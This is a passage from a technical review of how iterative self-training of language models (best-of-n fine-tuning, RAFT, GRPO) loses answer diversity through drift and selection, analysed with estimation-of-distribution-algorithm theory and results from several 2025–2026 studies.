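The crossover was consistent across the four runs, but this doesn't show whether drift or contraction caused it, because drift would also lower pass@64 in every run, although different runs would lose different problems. Each round used new tasks, so drift could not have acted on one prompt at a time, as it does in the idealised loop. Any loss must have come from habits the model applied to many tasks.

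Strozzi also counted the distinct correct programs per solved task, which rose from 2.79 to 4.05. This count can rise even as coverage shrinks, because a model that gets more attempts right has more chances to produce different programs, and the count excludes tasks the model fails. A fairer comparison would take the same number of correct programs from each model.

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) found a smaller and less certain loss of coverage. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base to filter and transform a range of whole numbers and report one result, such as the median. Training changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model. In each of three rounds, Chaudhry sampled 64 answers to each of 73 prompts, kept the correct ones, and used them to continue training the adapter from the previous round. A one-round version used the same total of 192 answers per prompt,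 all sampled from the base model.

Chaudhry also trained the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The greedy scores below come from 300 test problems and the pass@k scores from the first 100 of them. The scores are averages over three runs, except those for the base model and the random-reward control.

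| Training | Greedy accuracy | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3% | 80.3% | 98.0% |
| One round on correct answers | 66.9% | 83.0% | 95.3% |
| Three rounds on correct answers | 70.1% | 85.6% | 96.7% |
| GRPO | 77.8% | 92.7% | 96.7% |
| GRPO with random rewards (one run, 100 prompts) | 47.7% | 74.7% | 91.0% |

Three rounds of training scored 3.2 points higher than one round and 7.7 points lower than GRPO. The gain is not much larger than the difference of up to 2.3 points that Chaudhry saw when testing the same model on a different machine.

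All the trained models scored below the base at pass@64. On other prompt sets, one round of fine-tuning gave 94.0% and 96.3%, and GRPO gave 95.7% and 96.3%. But with only 100 problems, each one counts for a full percentage point, and Chaudhry treats the gap between GRPO and the base as within sampling uncertainty. Pass@64 was slightly higher after three rounds than after one, so repeating the loop did not make the loss worse. The random-reward run had the lowest pass@64, although its rewards did not favor any kind of answer, so pass@64 can fall simply because training has damaged the model.

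EDA theory would predict little drift in this experiment. The three rounds kept 7,828 answers, or about 36 per prompt per round. With exact refits, an elite of 36 would lose about 8% of its heterozygosity in three rounds. A clear test would need more rounds or far fewer kept answers.

Pass@k can also stay level while accuracy rises. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 4B solve logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The model judged its own answers, then trained on pairs of accepted and rejected ones with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Over three rounds, each continuing from the last, accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1%. Pass@1 rose in every round while pass@32 hardly changed, so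 the model became more reliable without measurably changing how many problems it could solve within 32 attempts.

### Solutions that the starting model almost never produces

A plain refit cannot bring in a solution that is missing from the elite. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested something close to this by drawing 1,408 answers to each problem from the untrained model to identify problems it rarely or never solved. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers significantly raised the success rate on zero to two of these problems per run, while fine-tuning on an outside teacher's answers did so on 8 to 11. On problems that the untrained model had never solved, no self-trained model got more than one of 128 attempts right.

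*Phantom Gains* also reports that multiplying all the starting success rates by the same factor would account for the self-trained models' gains, but not the teacher's. EDA theory predicts such gains because selection multiplies the probabilities of solutions that already appear.

ProRL, a reinforcement learning project that Strozzi describes, is a counterexample. It trained a model for thousands of steps on varied tasks and periodically reset the reference model used to limit how much the model changed. The trained model's pass@k rose at every k tested, and it solved some problems on which the base model had failed in every attempt. Strozzi's loop ran for only a few rounds, trained only on correct answers, and had no bonus for exploring. The failure to reach new solutions may therefore be specific to short loops that train a model only on its own correct answers.

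None of the experiments that used a verifier varied only the number of answers kept per prompt. If drift removes correct solutions, keeping 40 answers per prompt should preserve them about ten times as long as keeping four. Until someone runs that comparison and counts the surviving solutions, drift among correct answers remains a prediction.

### Hard prompts supply few examples

Chaudhry's training data show that the conditions for drift exist on hard prompts. One prompt set contained 34 hard problems, which the base model had solved at most once in eight attempts, and 66 easier ones. Chaudhry sampled 192 answers to each problem and kept 7,961 correct ones, 595 of them from the hard problems. That is about 17 per hard problem and 112 per easier one. An exact refit to 17 answers loses about 6% of the expected heterozygosity among correct solutions, compared with about 1% for 112.

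Most loops draw far fewer than 192 answers per prompt. The average success rate on these hard problems was about 9%, and at that rate four attempts would all fail 68% of the time. When at least one succeeded, the elite would usually be a single answer, and an exact refit would cause immediate fixation.

On the 100 hard test problems, the base model's greedy accuracy was 29.0%. Models trained on one round of correct answers scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO models scored between 40.7% and 58.0%. This fits the idea that small elites limit what a model learns about hard problems, and Chaudhry suggests that capping the number of kept answers per prompt might narrow the gap. But GRPO also differed in other ways, including a higher learning rate in some comparisons and 300 rounds of sampling. Chaudhry did not count distinct solutions, so the data don't show whether the models lost any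 on the hard problems.

### Falling entropy in longer training

Xiong and colleagues ran a loop for much longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics problems, with 1,024 prompts per round and four answers to each, and each round trained the current model further. Their variant of RAFT, called RAFT++, trains only on correct answers and limits how much each update can change the model. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but its entropy also fell faster on both models. After about 100 rounds its progress slowed noticeably, and GRPO overtook it.

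The final difference between RAFT++ and GRPO was small. With the Qwen model, RAFT++ averaged 56.1% on three mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 56.3%. With Llama, RAFT++ averaged 27.6% and GRPO 28.4%.

Entropy would fall in any successful self-training loop, because wrong answers become rarer. But this effect cannot explain why entropy fell further with RAFT++ than with GRPO, since GRPO ended up slightly more accurate.

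Drift is also an unlikely explanation. By round 100, the loop had used about 102,000 prompts from a collection of 860,000, so few can have come up twice, and no prompt's answers were narrowed round after round. Habits that span many prompts could still have drifted, but only slowly. If half of the 4,096 answers in each round were correct, an exact refit would reduce such a habit's heterozygosity by about 0.05% per round, or 5% over 100 rounds.

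It also differs from the contraction that the idealised loop predicts for a verifier, which stops once the wrong answers are gone. RAFT++ and GRPO used the same verifier and drew the same number of answers, so the difference between them must come from how they turned those answers into updates. Xiong and colleagues attribute it to GRPO's use of wrong answers, which they say helps the model keep exploring. When they loosened the limit on how much RAFT++ could raise a token's probability in one update, the Llama model's entropy stabilised and its later results improved. This supports their view that low entropy caused the slowdown, although the larger updates this change allowed may also explain the improvement.

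### Drift without a verifier

Once every answer passes the verifier, the idealised loop trains on unfiltered output. Experiments without a verifier can therefore show how fast drift acts in a real language model. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) built a loop that closely resembles an EDA, because only text passes from one generation to the next. In each generation, the model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs. A filter rejected very short or repetitive texts, and the first 2,100 that passed became the training set for a fresh copy of the base model.

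For an elite of 2,100, drift theory predicts that a common feature loses about 0.05% of its heterozygosity per generation. Liu and Han measured the fraction of four-word sequences that were distinct across 800 texts. For two StableLM models, with 1.6 and 3 billion parameters, the fraction was 0.999 both at the start and after five generations. It was still 0.998 after five generations when the smaller model continued from its previous weights, so restarting from the base model was not what preserved diversity.

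These results agree with the prediction, but the measure can give nonsense a high score if the texts differ from one another. Another model, Granite-3.3-2B, scored 0.996 after three generations because no two of its texts were alike, even though 93% of them contained long runs of symbols.

Liu and Han also found, unexpectedly, that reusing a random seed made diversity fall much faster. Many researchers generate text with vLLM, a program that uses random numbers to choose each token. If the user sets one seed for a whole batch, vLLM uses the same random numbers at the same position in every text, so unrelated texts tend to contain the same phrases in the same places. Fine-tuning on these texts makes those phrases more likely, and if the next generation uses the same seed, the same random numbers make them more likely still.

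When all texts shared one fixed seed, the distinct fraction for the smaller StableLM model fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations, and one phrase appeared in every text. Across seven models from five families, the final fraction ranged from 0.045 to 0.38. Giving each text its own seed kept the fraction at 0.98 or above for all seven.

If fine-tuning acts like a PBIL update, independent sampling adds a variance of $\rho^2p(1-p)/2{,}100$ to a token's probability p in each generation. When all texts share their random numbers, Liu and Han calculate that the variance at a given position is

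$$\rho^2\,\frac{p(1-p)^2}{2-p}.$$

For a rare token, this error is as large as it would be if the elite had contained only two texts. When every generation uses the same shared seed, the errors are in the same direction and accumulate. When the seed changed each generation, the errors were still large but their direction was random, and the distinct fraction fell only to 0.955.

This kind of collapse could mislead anyone using repeated runs to tell drift from contraction. Runs with the same seed would agree, as in contraction, while runs with different seeds would settle on different phrases, as in drift. The best clue is the speed of the collapse, since drift in an elite of 2,100 independent texts could not make a phrase universal in three generations. Liu and Han found signs of the problem in the published data of one peer-reviewed study, where three quarters of the texts in one iteration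 each appeared 54 to 60 times.

### Sampling settings that act as selection

A self-training loop without a verifier can still favor some outputs over others, because sampling at a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, however many samples are drawn. At temperature 0.7, each token's probability is raised to the power 1/0.7 and rescaled. If each new model matched the distribution it was trained on exactly, these powers would multiply, so after six generations a choice between two tokens at 60% and 40% would become 97% and 3%.

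Liu and Han ran their smaller StableLM model at this temperature, with independent seeds and the same elite size as before. The distinct fraction fell from 0.991 to 0.916 in six generations, but at temperature 1 it had not changed in five. Changing the selection strength at a fixed elite size changed the rate of loss, which suggests contraction, although each setting had only one or two runs.

Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, varied these settings more systematically. Srivastava trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own text for nine generations, continuing from the previous model each time. The experiments varied temperature and top-p, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. For measurement, all the models then generated text with the same setting. Each row below is an average over five runs. The last column shows the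 factor by which perplexity on human text increased. Higher perplexity means that the model predicted the text less well.

| Training sampler | Change in number of distinct words | Change in collision entropy (bits) | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, all tokens | −43% | +0.94 | 3.8 times |
| Temperature 0.9, all tokens | −87% | −0.89 | 7.8 times |
| Temperature 0.7, all tokens | −95% | −1.50 | 11.6 times |
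| Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 | −95% | −1.22 | 22.4 times |
| Temperature 1.1, all tokens | +85% | +4.87 | 8.1 times |

Collision entropy is $-\log_2(1-H)$, where H is heterozygosity. A rise of 0.94 bits means that two words chosen at random from the text are about half as likely to match as before.

The lower rows show a strong effect of selection. Srivastava repeated the comparison between top-p 0.8 and unrestricted sampling in ten settings, covering several models and five languages. In all ten, every run with restricted sampling ended with lower entropy than every unrestricted run. Contraction predicts this agreement between runs, although Srivastava compared their overall diversity, not which words survived. In one apparent exception, entropy rose despite restricted sampling because a default setting penalised repeated words. Entropy fell as usual once Srivastava turned that setting off.

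The first row is harder to explain. Drift could have caused the loss of distinct words, but it cannot raise expected heterozygosity, which rose here because the most common words, such as articles and prepositions, lost much of their share. Fine-tuning must therefore have changed the word distribution in a way that an exact refit would not. Srivastava reproduced part of the pattern in a simulation without a neural network, where each refit added a small equal probability to every word, much like the Laplace correction in an EDA. The experiment did not vary the amount of training text, so we cannot tell how much of the loss of rare words was due to drift.

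Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, tracked 17 features of language in five models of 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In each of ten rounds, every model wrote 3,000 texts and continued training on them. In GPT-2, connecting words such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled in frequency, while question marks fell by 92% and passive constructions by 56%.

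Drift is too weak to explain changes this large. The 3,000 texts contain about 768,000 tokens, so a feature that occurs once per thousand tokens appears about 770 times. Sampling error would typically change its frequency by 4% per round and by about 11% over ten rounds. Drift should also affect rare features most, and raise or lower frequencies at random. Liu found that a feature's frequency was only weakly related to its rate of decline (a rank correlation of 0.23 across the five models). The number of nested grammatical relations a feature required was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.54.

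The correlation disappeared in a control that trained on human text, which suggests that the loop itself caused the pattern. There are exceptions, however. Exclamation marks, for example, fell by 99% even though they require no grammatical structure. The sampler used temperature 0.9 and excluded unlikely tokens, so it already favored the model's most probable outputs. Together with the regular pattern across models, this suggests contraction.

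### How much of this applies to models in use

One objection is that developers may rarely put a model through many rounds of best-of-n self-training. The training of Olmo 3, an open family of language models with published training data, supports this. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the reasoning version, Think, was first trained to imitate about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, then went through one stage of DPO and one of reinforcement learning with verifiers. Instruct, the version without written-out reasoning, started from the model produced by Think's first stage and was trained on examples from several other models before going through the same two later stages. Neither recipe includes repeated fine-tuning on the model's own best answers.

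Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety each stage removed. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and compared the answers' meanings with a separate language model. The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity:

| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
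| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of Think's loss of diversity came from imitating other models, which is not self-training, so a finished model's narrow range is poor evidence that it went through a loop like an EDA's. RL-Zero learned from its own verified answers and kept nearly all its diversity, but it also changed much less in other ways. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it solved between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

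Karouzos and colleagues also separate the removal of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones, which most of the pass@k studies cannot do. When they compared only correct answers, between 57% and 64% of the overall loss of diversity remained on mathematics tasks, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a programming test. Whether a drop in overall diversity is mostly harmless or mostly a loss of good alternatives may therefore depend on the task.

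One open recipe does not show what other laboratories do, and researchers are still developing methods with repeated rounds. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), for example, repeats generation, checking and training several times. The model writes new problems for each round, and the developers remove any that duplicate earlier ones.

Reinforcement learning with verifiers is also a repeated loop, even when a recipe lists it as a single stage. Chaudhry's GRPO runs drew new answers from the current model 300 times, compared with three for repeated fine-tuning. Long loops are therefore common in current practice, but most of them learn from wrong answers as well as right ones and update the model in small steps instead of refitting it as an EDA would.

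## How gradient updates change the loop

The idealised loop replaces the model's distribution with the answer frequencies in the elite in a single step. Fine-tuning instead adjusts billions of shared parameters along a gradient, and often stops before the model matches its training answers. Some effects of this preserve variety, but others remove variety that an exact refit would have kept.

### Small steps and the natural gradient

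A low learning rate and few passes over the kept answers move a model only part of the way towards them, much as a small ρ does in PBIL. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) showed that PBIL is a gradient method. Its framework, information-geometric optimisation (IGO), turns any smooth family of probability distributions into a search algorithm. The algorithm weights each sample by its rank and follows the natural gradient of the weighted log-likelihood.

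An ordinary gradient gives the direction that improves the objective most for a given change in the parameters. The natural gradient gives the direction that improves it most for a given KL divergence between the old and new distributions, so it doesn't depend on how the distribution is parameterized. It equals the ordinary gradient divided by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in a parameter changes the distribution.

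For a bit that is 1 with probability p, the log-likelihood of a sampled value x has slope $(x-p)/(p(1-p))$, and the Fisher information is $1/(p(1-p))$. Dividing one by the other leaves $x-p$. If a share f of the elite has a 1, the average step is

$$p' = p + \rho\,(f-p).$$

This is PBIL's update, where ρ is the step size. Akimoto and Ollivier (2012) proved in *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* that any step size up to 1 steadily improves a chosen quantile of the scores, such as the median.

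Small steps slow drift in proportion to ρ², and they also reduce contraction. Take the Gaussian search on a slope, with $z$ and $d$ as in the earlier table of selection strengths. One round now multiplies the variance by

$$1+\rho d\,(z-\rho d).$$

When the search keeps the best half of its samples, the mean can move 2.0 initial standard deviations under a full refit. With ρ = 0.1, it can move 25 of them, but covering 90% of that distance takes about 720 rounds. When the search keeps only the best tenth, any ρ below 0.73 makes the spread grow, so the search never stalls.

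These figures are for an algorithm that blends the old distribution with the elite, then fits a Gaussian to the result. Ollivier and colleagues warn that averaging the old and new parameters directly, as users of the cross-entropy method often do, almost always shrinks the spread.

### Where fine-tuning departs from the natural gradient

A natural gradient for a language model would need a Fisher matrix with a row and a column for each of billions of parameters, so developers normally use the ordinary gradient, rescaled by an optimiser. To see what difference this makes, suppose that each possible answer to a prompt has its own score $z_i$, called a logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

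$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If answer i has probability $p_i$ and makes up a share $f_i$ of the kept answers, one ordinary gradient step with learning rate η adds $\eta(f_i-p_i)$ to its logit. PBIL adds a multiple of the same difference to the probability itself.

This small change matters when two answers are equally good. Suppose that A and B are right and C is wrong, with starting probabilities of 30%, 10% and 60%. The model takes one small step per batch, and every batch contains unlimited samples. A fills three times as much of the elite as B, so its logit rises three times as fast and its lead grows:

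| Right answers in total | A and B under PBIL | A and B under ordinary gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 30% and 10% | 30% and 10% |
| 90% | 67.5% and 22.5% | 80% and 10% |
| 99% | 74% and 25% | 95% and 4% |

The idealised loop with a verifier has no such contraction among right answers. Taking many gradient steps on each batch would prevent the contraction, because the model would converge on the elite's frequencies, where A is three times as common as B. The effect should therefore be strongest in reinforcement learning, which takes only a few steps before drawing new answers.

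Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, found a collapse of this kind in a toy task. Their model picks three letters in a row, each from the same four options, and six of the 64 possible sequences earn the reward. After training with GRPO, the model produced only one of the six. That sequence may have become more likely than the others by chance, and the gradient updates would then have widened the gap.

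The ordinary gradient can also favour one solution because of how the parameters are written. Ollivier and colleagues tested a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural model, on a 40-bit problem with two equally good optima that are exact opposites. They drew 10,000 samples per round, which kept drift small. In 300 runs, the ordinary gradient always lost one optimum, while the natural gradient usually kept both. The ordinary gradient consistently drove the model's one hidden unit to 1, which Ollivier and colleagues traced to an asymmetry in the usual 0-or-1 coding of the units. A language model might likewise drop one of two equally good methods because the other is easier to reinforce, but a result from one tiny network is only weak evidence for that.

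### Why a softmax never quite reaches fixation

Unlike an exact refit, a softmax can't give any answer probability 0, because $e^z$ is positive for every finite logit. The practical question is how long a rare answer would take to reappear.

The chance that n samples include an answer with probability p is $1-(1-p)^n$. If p is one in a million, an even chance requires about 693,000 samples, and a 95% chance requires about 3 million. A developer who draws 64 answers to the prompt in each round would need nearly 11,000 rounds for an even chance, so loops that run for three or ten rounds have in effect lost the answer. If the sampler also cuts off unlikely tokens, as top-p sampling does, the probability can become exactly zero.

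PBIL's probabilities never reach zero either, yet a rare value's probability can fall so fast that the value is never sampled again, as Doerr and Zheng showed. A softmax loses rare values more slowly. When a value is missing from the elite, PBIL multiplies its probability by 1 − ρ, but a gradient step lowers its logit by only ηp, which is tiny for a rare value. In the earlier example with μ = 10 and p = 0.005, PBIL lost the value for good at least half the time. A softmax with a single logit and η = 0.4 (equivalent to ρ = 0.1 when p is 1/2) has only about a 1% chance of missing it for the next 100 rounds, and the value always returns if the run never ends.

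Recovery is slow for the same reason. Suppose one of ten kept answers is the one-in-a-million answer and the other nine are the model's usual answer. An exact refit would raise the rare answer's probability to 10%. One gradient step with η = 0.5 would raise its odds by only 11%, so its probability would remain about one in a million.

Real training probably offers less protection than this. Xiong and colleagues, for example, used the optimiser AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so small but persistent gradients can produce sizeable steps. A language model also has no separate logit for each answer, because every answer depends on parameters shared with other prompts.

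### Habits that spread between prompts

After a small gradient step on answer y to prompt x, the log-probability of another answer y′ to another prompt x′ changes by approximately

$$\eta\;\nabla\log p(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla\log p(y\mid x).$$

If each prompt had its own parameters, this product would be zero for any two different prompts, but in a language model it is usually nonzero.

Sharing parameters across problems can reduce coverage even without drift. Suppose that 60% of the training problems can be solved only by algebra and 40% only by trial and error, and that a model uses algebra with the same probability on every problem. Each round, the developers keep every correct answer and refit the model exactly to those answers. Algebra starts at 50%, and its odds rise by a factor of 1.5 per round because algebra problems are 1.5 times as common. After ten rounds, the model uses algebra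 98% of the time. Its pass@1 has risen from 50% to 60%, while its pass@64 has fallen from 100% to 87%. In this example, the crossover that Strozzi found comes entirely from selection.

When the training set includes at most one correct answer per problem, with four attempts at each, the model settles at about 64% algebra instead of abandoning trial and error. The limit stops problems that the model already solves easily from filling the training set with the method that suits them, which supports Chaudhry's suggestion of a cap.

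A real language model's method depends on the problem, so its habits carry over only partly from one problem to another. But there is evidence that training on one set of problems can narrow a model's outputs on others. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. When they trained only on the model's correct answers, its entropy fell rapidly on held-out test problems. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports the same pattern on validation data.

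Shared parameters may also help a model recover a method that self-training has made rare on one kind of prompt, as long as other prompts keep it in use. Zhu and colleagues ran a second experiment on Qwen3-4B, which can either write out long reasoning (its thinking mode) or answer without it. In thinking mode, it solves 94.5% of the MATH test problems at the first attempt. They trained only the other mode. GRPO brought it to 93.9%, presumably by drawing on skills that the model already used in thinking mode, while training only on correct answers didn't improve it at all. No method had been lost in this experiment, so it doesn't show that such a recovery happens.

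### Learners that smooth and learners that sharpen

Even with unlimited samples and long training, a neural network may not reproduce the frequencies in its training data. Giorgio Gilestro measured this in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* by running several small networks through a self-training loop without a verifier and comparing them with pure drift.

Two networks that generate sequences, one recurrent and one feedforward, smoothed the distribution by giving some probability to items absent from their training data, so they collapsed more slowly than drift predicts. An image autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct pictures, sharpened the distribution by concentrating on the most common kinds of image, and it collapsed faster than drift predicts. It started with thirty kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses) and produced only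 one kind after fifteen generations.

Gilestro reproduced both departures by adding a single adjustment to the exact refit. To model smoothing, each refit mixes in a little of a fixed prior distribution:

$$p_i' = (1-m)\,f_i + m\,\pi_i,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the prior and m a small mutation rate. This is what the Laplace correction does in an EDA. To model sharpening, each refit raises the frequencies to a power $1/T$, with T below 1, and rescales them. At T = 0.9, two kinds at 60% and 40% would reach 88% and 12% after fifteen generations even with unlimited samples, so sharpening is a form of contraction.

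Some of the variety that smoothing preserves isn't useful. Gilestro found that the sequence networks retained spurious variants, and that counting surviving kinds made these networks look healthier than they were. A verifier could reject the spurious variants and keep any lost solution that smoothing happened to recover. Smoothing would then act like mutation in a genetic algorithm.

Gilestro did not measure this bias in language models. In Srivastava's GPT-2 runs at temperature 1, heterozygosity rose, which looked more like smoothing than sharpening. But GPT-2 is small and old, and those runs had no verifier. It is still unknown whether a large model smooths or sharpens when it trains on its own verified answers.

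### Continuing from the last model or restarting

Developers can fine-tune the latest model in each round, as RAFT does, or go back to the original model and fine-tune that on the new answers, as STaR does. Under an exact refit the choice makes no difference, because the new model depends only on the elite. It does matter when training moves the model only part of the way. If $p_0$ is a feature's probability in the original model, restarting gives

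$$p_{t+1} = (1-\rho)\,p_0 + \rho f_t,$$

where $f_t$ is the feature's share of the latest elite. Continuing puts $p_t$ in place of $p_0$.

A model that continues from the previous round will eventually lose a neutral feature to drift, however small ρ is. Restarting from the original model restores part of the original variety in every round, so the loss of variety levels off. With an elite of four, a model that restarts keeps on average 92% of the feature's original variance if ρ = 0.5 and 48% if ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 1, it eventually loses all of that variance.

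Restarting also brings back the original model's mistakes. If 60% of its answers were wrong and ρ = 0.5, a loop that restarts gives 30% wrong answers after every round, while one that continues gives 30%, 15% and then 7.5%. Developers can remove more mistakes by training harder in each round, but this raises ρ and gives up the protection.

The limited evidence fits this account. Liu and Han found almost no difference between restarting and continuing over five generations, but with an elite of 2,100 texts there was little drift to prevent. Gilestro's autoencoder collapsed even though each generation trained a fresh copy, but that copy started untrained and so had no variety from earlier training. Xiong and colleagues note that RAFT and STaR differ in whether they restart or continue, but don't compare the two choices experimentally.

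### What wrong answers teach

Reinforcement learning can use rejected answers as well as kept ones. The policy gradient, which gives the direction of the update, is

$$\nabla J = E_{y\sim p}\left[A(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)\right],$$

where the advantage $A(y)$ is positive for answers that the update should reinforce and negative for those it should discourage. In GRPO it is the answer's reward minus the average of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation.

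When each answer has its own logit, sampling y changes the logit of every answer i by

$$\eta A(y)\left(\mathbf{1}[i=y]-p_i\right),$$

where the bracket begins with 1 for the sampled answer and 0 for all the others. Answers that nobody sampled therefore move too, by $-\eta A(y)\,p_i$. They fall when the sampled answer was right and rise when it was wrong, and likely answers move most.

Suppose that three answers have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and that one update with η = 0.5 and an advantage of −1 penalises one of them:

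| Penalised answer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| First | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Third | 66% | 29% | 5% |

Penalising the most likely answer spreads probability more evenly. *e3* (2025) proves that when this answer is wrong, a small enough penalty on it increases entropy. If the rarest answer is penalised instead, the most likely answer gains the most probability, and even the second most likely loses a little. Peng and colleagues call this the squeeze effect.

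Zhu and colleagues compared training on right answers only with training on wrong answers only. These are their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |

Training only by penalizing wrong answers raised accuracy almost as much as GRPO did, without reducing pass@256, and the model's entropy stayed close to where it started. Zhu and colleagues explain that penalizing a wrong answer moves its probability to other plausible answers, while rewarding a correct one takes probability away from them. *ExPO* (2025) adds that penalties alone aren't effective unless the model already gives the correct answers a high probability.

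Their explanation is incomplete because it describes single samples. The average of $\nabla\log p(y)$ over all of a model's answers is zero, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average update. Training on right answers only (rewards of 1 and 0) and training on wrong answers only (rewards of 0 and −1) differ by such a constant, so they would have the same effect with unlimited samples and a single small step.

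The difference must therefore come from finite samples or from details of the training. Zhu and colleagues update the model at least four times on each batch and divide each answer's update by its length. Dividing by length favours short right answers and penalises long wrong ones less. This may be why answers in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* became shorter with right-only training and longer with wrong-only training.

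Finite samples matter most on prompts that the model has already solved. Right-only training still reinforces whichever correct answers happen to be sampled, which causes drift. Wrong-only training and GRPO stop this drift on a prompt when all its sampled answers are right, because wrong-only training has nothing to penalise and every advantage in GRPO is zero. Habits learned on other prompts can still carry over. Zhu and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems in batches of 1,024 prompts, so each problem came up about every seven batches and drift on solved prompts had many chances to occur.

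Some EDAs use losing samples in the same way. Ollivier and colleagues note that PBIL may raise a bit's probability just because most samples, good and bad, have a 1 there. The compact genetic algorithm avoids this by giving the winner and loser opposite weights. GRPO does the same when a prompt has two answers, one right and one wrong, giving them advantages of 1 and −1. But neutral features still drift when the two samples differ on them.

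### The pull of a KL penalty

Many reinforcement-learning recipes also charge the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. They subtract β times the KL divergence between the two from the expected reward. If the reference model gives answer i probability $q_i$, the penalty changes the answer's logit by

$$-\eta\beta\,p_i\left(\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}-\mathrm{KL}\right).$$

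The penalty pushes up the share of an answer that has fallen far below its reference share, even if that answer has not been sampled recently. But the push contains the factor $p_i$, so it is weak for the rarest answers. Trainers often estimate the penalty from sampled answers, which makes its effect on rare answers noisy.

With a fixed reference model, the probabilities settle at the RLHF solution described earlier, in proportion to $q_i e^{r_i/\beta}$, where $r_i$ is the reward. Equally good answers therefore return to their original ratio. In the A, B and C example, a β of 0.1 leads to 75% for A, 25% for B and almost nothing for C, which undoes the growing lead that ordinary gradient steps gave to A. A stronger penalty also leaves more probability on wrong answers, with C keeping 17% at β = 0.5. If developers keep resetting the reference to the current model, the penalty no longer pulls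 the model back to its starting point and only limits the size of each step, like a small ρ.

Zhu and colleagues report that developers of reasoning models often make β very small or drop the penalty because this improves performance. Nothing in those loops then restores equally good answers to their original proportions.

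## How fresh prompts, human data and retained data change the loop

Fixation is permanent in a simple EDA partly because each new model learns only from samples of the previous one, which is the first of Shapiro's two assumptions. Developers of language models often break this assumption by writing new prompts, adding human answers or retraining on answers from earlier rounds. New prompts stop the loop from refitting the same answer distribution, but they don't supply answers. Human answers can bring back a solution the model has lost, while answers from earlier rounds can only preserve what the model could once produce.

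### New prompts

Suppose each round uses 1,000 prompts and keeps four correct answers to each. If the same prompts return every round, each has an elite of four, and refitting the model exactly to those four answers removes 25% of the variety among the prompt's correct answers each round. If the developers never reuse a prompt, this loss cannot build up on any one prompt. Drift can then accumulate only in habits that shared parameters carry between prompts. The elite for such a habit is all 4,000 kept answers, so the habit loses only 0.025% of its variety per round.

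New prompts offer less protection from contraction, which a large elite doesn't slow. In *EliteReplay*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) measured how far training narrows a model's answers to questions outside the training set. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to write database queries, using GRPO and three variants meant to preserve diversity or raise pass@k. They sorted correct queries into strategies by structure, so joining two tables and nesting one query inside another counted as different strategies. On new questions, the trained models produced only 34% to 39% of the base model's correct strategies. On a second test set, whose databases never appeared in training, they produced 30% to 37%. No refit had included these questions, so the loss must have spread to them through shared parameters.

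Some of this shortfall is sampling error. If the base model uses a strategy once in 128 attempts on average, a second batch of 128 would miss it 37% of the time even without training. But another training method in the same study retained about 60% of the strategies, so sampling error cannot explain the whole loss.

The same model still answers the new prompts. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) reports that training on independent samples barely improved pass@8 on hard programming problems, even with 16 times as many samples. A larger sample reduces drift, but it mostly adds solutions that the model already produces often.

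New prompts may still help indirectly, for instance if a neglected method is the easiest way to solve them. In *Beyond Pass@1* (2025), new variants of the training problems kept entropy stable during reinforcement learning and raised pass@k even at k = 1,024. However, prompts that the model writes are not fully outside data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) warns that repeated training on a model's own output may put increasing weight on its most common patterns. The prompts could then become less varied along with the answers.

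### Human answers as migrants

Answers from outside the model can add solutions that it almost never finds, as the teacher's answers did in *Phantom Gains*. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro compares such data to migrants entering a small population. Each round adds m new samples from a fixed outside source to the μ samples from the model, then refits the model exactly to the combined set.

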